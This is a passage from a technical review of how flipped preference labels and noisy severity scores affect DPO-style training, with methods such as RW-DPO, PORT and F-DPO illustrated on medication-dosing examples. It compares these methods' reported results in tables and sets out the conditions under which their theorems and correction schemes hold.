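[(1 − ε)·ℓ(z) − ε·ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

If ε is the true flip rate and flips are random, averaging this loss over the flips gives the plain DPO loss on clean labels. Conservative DPO lacks this property. The table compares how strongly the three losses push towards the answer marked as preferred when ε = 0.2.

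| βΔ | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |

Conservative DPO widens the gap only up to 1.39 and narrows any larger gap. Robust DPO keeps widening it, with a push that stays above 0.33 however large the gap becomes, so it loses most of the fading that Rafailov and colleagues considered important. Neither loss identifies which labels are wrong, and both still push hard when the model's ranking contradicts the label.

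A developer could set ε separately for each severity grade. With the flip rates in the example, conservative DPO would then aim for a gap of 1.39 on severe pairs and 2.94 on mild ones. The smaller target suits the severe labels because they are less reliable, but severity weighting is meant to produce a larger gap on severe pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) develops a loss, FA-DPO, in which the flip probability depends on the pair. Severity could be one of the features that predict that probability.

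Experiments have given conflicting results on whether conservative and robust DPO help in practice. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) compares them on general preference data from Anthropic, over ten random seeds. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) and *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) include them as baselines for the methods they propose. All three studies flipped labels at random, and the table shows win rates with 30% flipped. The opponents differ between studies, so win rates can only be compared within a row.

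| Study | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On Symmetric Losses* | 81.5% | 80.6% | 81.0% |
| Luo and colleagues | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |
| Zhu, Wei and colleagues (LLaMA2-7B) | 56.8% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Conservative DPO was worse than plain DPO in one study, better in another and about the same in the third. Robust DPO did better overall, but it showed no gain in the study with the most seeds. These results give little reason to expect either loss to reliably protect a severity-weighted model.

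Some other methods score higher than plain DPO with noisy labels but were already ahead with clean ones. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu et al., 2024) proposes Dr. DPO, which optimises for a worst-case distribution of the training pairs. With 40% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO distinguished preferred from dispreferred answers with 58.83% accuracy, compared with 55.23% for plain DPO. Without flips, the figures were 66.22% and 63.63%, so about 2.6 points of the 3.6-point lead were already present with clean labels. *On Symmetric Losses* reports a similar pattern for ROPO, which learns a weight for each pair and can discard suspicious ones. ROPO led plain DPO by 1.8 points with clean labels and by 1.6 points with 40% flipped.

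### When a severe error looks like a flip

Methods for finding individual flipped labels usually look for pairs where the model's preference differs from the label. This can fail on the pairs that severity weighting emphasises. Suppose a training set covers many drugs that patients take once a day. One pair correctly ranks weekly methotrexate above daily methotrexate. Another pair is flipped and ranks weekly amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, above the correct daily dose. Training on the other drugs raises the probability of "day" in both cases, so both pairs might reach βΔ = −1. They would then have the same loss, 1.31, and the same push, 0.73.

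The loss and the gap can't show that the methotrexate label is right and the amlodipine label is wrong. A robust method that reduces the weight of both pairs would protect the model from the wrong amlodipine label but leave it more likely to recommend a fatal overdose. If a grader had given both pairs a high severity score, severity weighting would make that recommendation less likely but increase the influence of the wrong label. Telling the pairs apart requires outside information, such as a drug reference or a second clinician.

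If a model still disagrees with a preference label after a lot of training, that is weak evidence that the label is flipped. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) tracked whether models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the dispreferred one. In DPO runs on three sizes of model, training rarely corrected a wrong ranking before the model began to overfit. The loss fell mainly because the gap widened for pairs the model already ranked correctly. A pair that a model still ranks wrongly may therefore have a correct label that DPO has failed to teach.

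Because Δ measures change from the reference model, it can also be positive while the model still ranks the overdose first. A method that uses Δ would classify such a pair as learned, while a method that uses the answers' current probabilities might still flag it as suspicious.

*wDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies winsorizing, which replaces extreme values with less extreme ones, to DPO. A revised version of the paper, *CompassDPO* (2026), uses the model's implicit reward gap, βΔ, to regulate training when comparisons are unreliable. The methotrexate and amlodipine pairs have the same βΔ, so this signal alone could not separate them. Zhu, Wei and colleagues list wDPO among their baselines but report no score for it in their main comparisons.

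Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) address weak preferences rather than flipped ones in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. Their loss penalises overconfidence when the preference signal is weak, and they tested it on a public-health task as well as standard benchmarks. The penalty could conflict with severity weighting. If only 40% of clinicians would send a patient with chest pain to hospital, the penalty would keep the model close to undecided, while a severity weight would move it towards sending the patient, which is the safer answer.

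### Reliability-weighted DPO

Luo and colleagues estimate the reliability of every label during training. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability q between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the observed label as

q·σ(βΔ) + (1 − q)·σ(−βΔ)

If q = 1, the loss is plain DPO. If q = ½, the pair has no influence, and if q = 0, the label is reversed. Small reductions in q greatly weaken the push on pairs where the model's ranking is the opposite of the label. At βΔ = −3, the push is 0.95 for q = 1, 0.26 for q = 0.9 and only 0.02 for q = 0.6. A severity weight of 5 would raise the push at q = 0.6 to 0.11, still far below the 0.95 of unweighted DPO.

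Training starts with an ordinary DPO run. RW-DPO then divides each pair's βΔ by a measure of the typical spread across pairs. A pair keeps a reliability of q = 1 unless the result is below a chosen cut-off, which means the model's ranking clearly contradicts the label. A penalty discourages low values of q, but it is capped, so q can fall to 0 for a strongly contradicted pair. The model then trains again with the new reliabilities, and the two steps alternate.

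Luo and colleagues prove a limit on what any such method can do with one label per pair. Even if the true βΔ is known, and a flip is as likely as a correct label, the lowest possible error rate in deciding whether the label is flipped is

1 / (1 + e^|βΔ|)

This is 27% for a gap of 1 and 4.7% for a gap of 3. To identify every flip among n pairs, the gaps have to grow roughly as fast as log n, which is about 6.9 for 1,000 pairs. A label on a close clinical decision will therefore stay doubtful whatever loss is used, and only another judgement can resolve it.

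Luo and colleagues also prove that, as the dataset grows, RW-DPO recovers the right preference direction and identifies most detectable flips, even if a fixed share of labels is wrong. The proof assumes that the preference gap is a linear function of a fixed number of features and that the true gaps grow faster than log n. It also assumes that every label is either fully reliable or fully reversed, and that the initial DPO fit points in nearly the right direction. They note that flips tied to particular features can violate this last assumption. This could be a problem for severity weighting, because flips may be concentrated among severe errors, and high weights would increase their influence on the initial fit.

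In simulations that matched the linear model, RW-DPO flagged 95% of flipped labels and only 0.8% of correct ones, provided the flips were on clear-cut pairs. The language model experiment used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, trained on 19,852 general comparisons. The table shows win rates against plain DPO trained on clean labels. PLC-DPO is another recent method that adjusts each pair according to the model's disagreement.

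| Labels flipped | Plain DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO's win rate did not fall as flips became more common, which is a strong result for average quality. Each figure comes from three seeds, and a separate reward model judged the answers. But Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the settings for the language model fall outside the conditions of the theorems. The model was also much worse at finding flips than the simulations were, flagging 30–31% of the flips and 11–13% of the correct labels.

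Detecting flipped labels also doesn't seem to explain most of the gain. PLC-DPO performed just as well, although it applied no more correction to flipped pairs than their share of the data would predict. Both methods beat plain DPO even when the experimenters had flipped no labels, though the original data may contain some wrong ones. Part of the benefit probably comes from training less strongly on pairs that are difficult for the model, whether or not their labels are right.

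If the language model flagged the 100 severe pairs in the example at the same rates, it would catch about 6 of the 20 flips, but about 10 of the 80 correct pairs would also lose weight. Those 10 would probably include the dangerous errors that the model most needs to correct. This is an inference from general preference data, and the rates could differ for medical errors.

The flags may be more useful for deciding which labels to check than for setting weights automatically. In the example, a clinician would re-read about 16 severe pairs to find 6 flips. Re-reading all 100 would take longer, but it would also find flips that match the model's predictions. If that review corrected 16 of the 20 severe flips and introduced no new mistakes, the flipped share would fall from 10.4% to 4.6% with the severity weights unchanged, a bigger improvement than halfway shrinkage achieves.

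### Token weights under label noise

PORT applies a similar idea to single tokens. It ranks the probabilities of all the tokens in a batch and compares the two answers position by position. With F⁺ and F⁻ as the ranks, from 0 to 1, of the tokens in the preferred and dispreferred answers, the weight is

1.5 · e^(−0.3(F⁻ − F⁺))

Because the exponent has a minus sign, positions where the model assigns a higher probability to the dispreferred token count for less. The paper's overview diagram shows the opposite sign, but the minus sign fits the paper's explanation and main formula.

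This weighting could work against severity grading. Suppose "day", in the dispreferred answer, has rank 0.6 and "week", in the preferred one, has rank 0.2, which gives a weight of 1.33. Once the model has learned the right dose, "day" has rank 0.1 and "week" has rank 0.7, and the weight rises to 1.80. The word that makes the dose fatal therefore gets less weight while the model still prefers it than after the model has learned to avoid it.

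PORT's token weights can range from 1.11 to 2.02, whereas plain DPO gives each token a weight of 1. PORT therefore increases the overall strength of the loss as well as shifting emphasis between tokens. Setting every weight to 1.5 would be the same as multiplying β by 1.5 inside σ. A run with that uniform weight would show how much of the improvement comes from choosing which tokens to emphasise.

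The theory behind PORT also suggests caution early in training. Zhu, Wei and colleagues look for weights that bring the gradient on noisy data closer to the gradient on clean data. They conclude that a token should count for less if its label is likely to be flipped and its gradient is large. The flip probability is unknown and the gradient takes a lot of computation, so they use token ranks as a substitute. Across 8,752 tokens, the ranks had a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity they replace, so they explain about a fifth of its variation.

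If every label has the same chance ε of being flipped, reducing the weight of suspicious pairs meets their condition for an improvement when ε exceeds the average of σ(−βΔ). That average is 0.5 at the start of training, so for any ε below one half, reducing the weight at that stage removes more correct information than noise. With 20% of labels flipped, the average has to fall below 0.2 before the reduction helps.

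The results are still good on general data. When Zhu, Wei and colleagues trained models on Anthropic's harmlessness data, an automatic evaluator judged the following shares of answers to be safe.

| Labels flipped | Plain DPO | PORT |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 56% |
| 30% | 42% | 55% |
| 40% | 38% | 53% |

PORT also did better than plain DPO when ambiguous pairs were the most likely to be flipped (49% compared with 38%). On another dataset, with 30% of pairs flipped at random, PORT's win rate for LLaMA2-7B was 67.6%, higher than every baseline. For Qwen3-4B it was 53.6%, almost the same as the 53.8% for SamS, a method that filters the training data.

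In a smaller experiment, Zhu, Wei and colleagues divided 128 pairs according to how clearly the untrained model already favoured the preferred answer. Under plain DPO, the losses of the two halves fell at nearly the same rate. Under PORT, the loss fell much more slowly for the pairs with little initial separation. A reward model agreed with the labels of only 59.4% of those pairs, compared with 82.8% of the others, so many of those labels may have been unreliable. But the slower half could easily include a pair whose wrong answer gives a methotrexate overdose and differs from the right answer by one word, and a delay in learning that pair would be harmful.

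### Correcting labels before adding a margin

F-DPO, the method of Chaduvula and colleagues, uses an outside judgement instead of the model's own disagreement. It swaps the answers in pairs that are misordered according to GPT-4o-mini's factuality labels, then adds its large margin wherever the two answers' labels differ. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini later graded as hallucinated, with the two steps separated.

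| Model | Plain DPO | Swapping only | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

Swapping the labels of misordered pairs reduced hallucinations in all five models, and combining the swap with a margin was clearly best on four of them. On the fifth, Gemma-2-9B, the margin added nothing once the labels had been corrected. The swap needs to come first, because a margin on a misordered pair would train the model to prefer the false answer even more strongly.

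But the margin-only runs may not have worked that way. F-DPO's formula gives a misordered pair a score of −1, so the margin changes sign and makes the pair easier to satisfy. With λ = 100 and β = 0.1, the push on such a pair would start at almost zero instead of 0.5. If the code follows the formula, the margin-only version learns little from misordered pairs, which would help explain why Chaduvula and colleagues found it robust to noisy labels.

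The TruthfulQA results help check GPT-4o-mini's grading because the benchmark has fixed correct answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Qwen2.5-14B chose the correct option for 50.0% of questions before training, 47.2% after plain DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. GPT-4o-mini's factuality scores also correlated with human ratings at 0.8 on a sample of outputs.

Swapping is only as safe as the labels it relies on. Suppose the original preferences misorder 10 of 100 pairs that each contain one factual and one false answer. If the labelling model labels about 90% of answers correctly and its mistakes are independent, about 2.8 pairs are misordered after swapping. Only one of them gets a margin, because in the others the model gives both answers the same label. But suppose its mistakes come from false information it has learned, so that it mislabels both answers in 10 pairs and labels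 the rest correctly. Ten pairs are still misordered after swapping, and all ten get the full margin. For a medical training set, this is a strong reason to have a clinician or a drug reference confirm a swap before the pair gets a high severity score.

### Noise in the scores themselves

No published experiment appears to have added errors to clinical severity scores, retrained the model and counted the resulting severe mistakes. Experiments on label flips don't measure the effect of wrong scores, because a pair can have the right label and the wrong score.

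Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, come closest to testing what happens when heavily weighted judgements are wrong. They used 2D-DPO, which divides each answer into segments and scores every segment from 0 to 4 for completeness, clarity, correctness, safety and helpfulness. Each segment's combined score multiplies its log-ratio, much as a weight on the rejected term does, but in both answers. To add noise, they drew a random number between 0 and 1 for each pair, subtracted it from the preferred answer's scores and added it to the dispreferred answer's. This always narrowed the difference between the two answers' scores, so the error was partly systematic.

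| Training of Pythia 6.9B | Scores used in evaluation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | clean | 58.9% |
| 2D-DPO, clean scores | clean | 43.3% |
| 2D-DPO, clean scores | noisy | 37.2% |
| Robust 2D-DPO, noisy scores | noisy | 45.6% |

Shashidhar and colleagues conclude from the fall from 43.3% to 37.2% that 2D-DPO is sensitive to noise. But they added noise only to the evaluation scores in that comparison, so it doesn't show how noisy scores affect training. To test that, they would have needed to train ordinary 2D-DPO on noisy scores. Plain DPO, which ignores the scores, also had a higher win rate than every weighted version. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much score noise a useful weighting method could tolerate.

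For margins, there is more relevant theory. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, use the difference G between two answers' quality ratings as a margin:

−log σ(βΔ − (β/β₁)·G)

A larger constant β₁ reflects less trust in the ratings. Doubling β₁ halves every margin and moves the loss closer to plain DPO, so raising it affects margins the way shrinkage affects pair weights. The paper proves that accurate ratings can make learning much faster than preference labels alone, and it reports that its methods tolerate some inaccuracy in the ratings, in theory and in experiments.

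Their measure of inaccuracy, the average squared error in the rating differences, may be too forgiving for severity scores. An error of 3 points on 1% of pairs gives the same average, 0.09, as an error of 0.3 points on every pair. If that 1% contains the fatal overdoses, the average would look reassuring even though the scores were badly wrong on the most important pairs.

In the policy that Viano and colleagues derive, an answer's probability is proportional to π_ref·e^(r/β + r̂/β₁), where r̂ is its rating. Overrating a dangerous answer by one point therefore multiplies its relative probability by e^(1/β₁), which is 2.7 if β₁ = 1 but about 55 if β₁ = 0.25. Viano and colleagues tried five values of β₁ on one general-purpose model and chose the one that performed best. In medicine, a developer would also need to check how each value affects the rare errors with the highest severity, since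 average performance could hide a dangerous mistake in their ratings.
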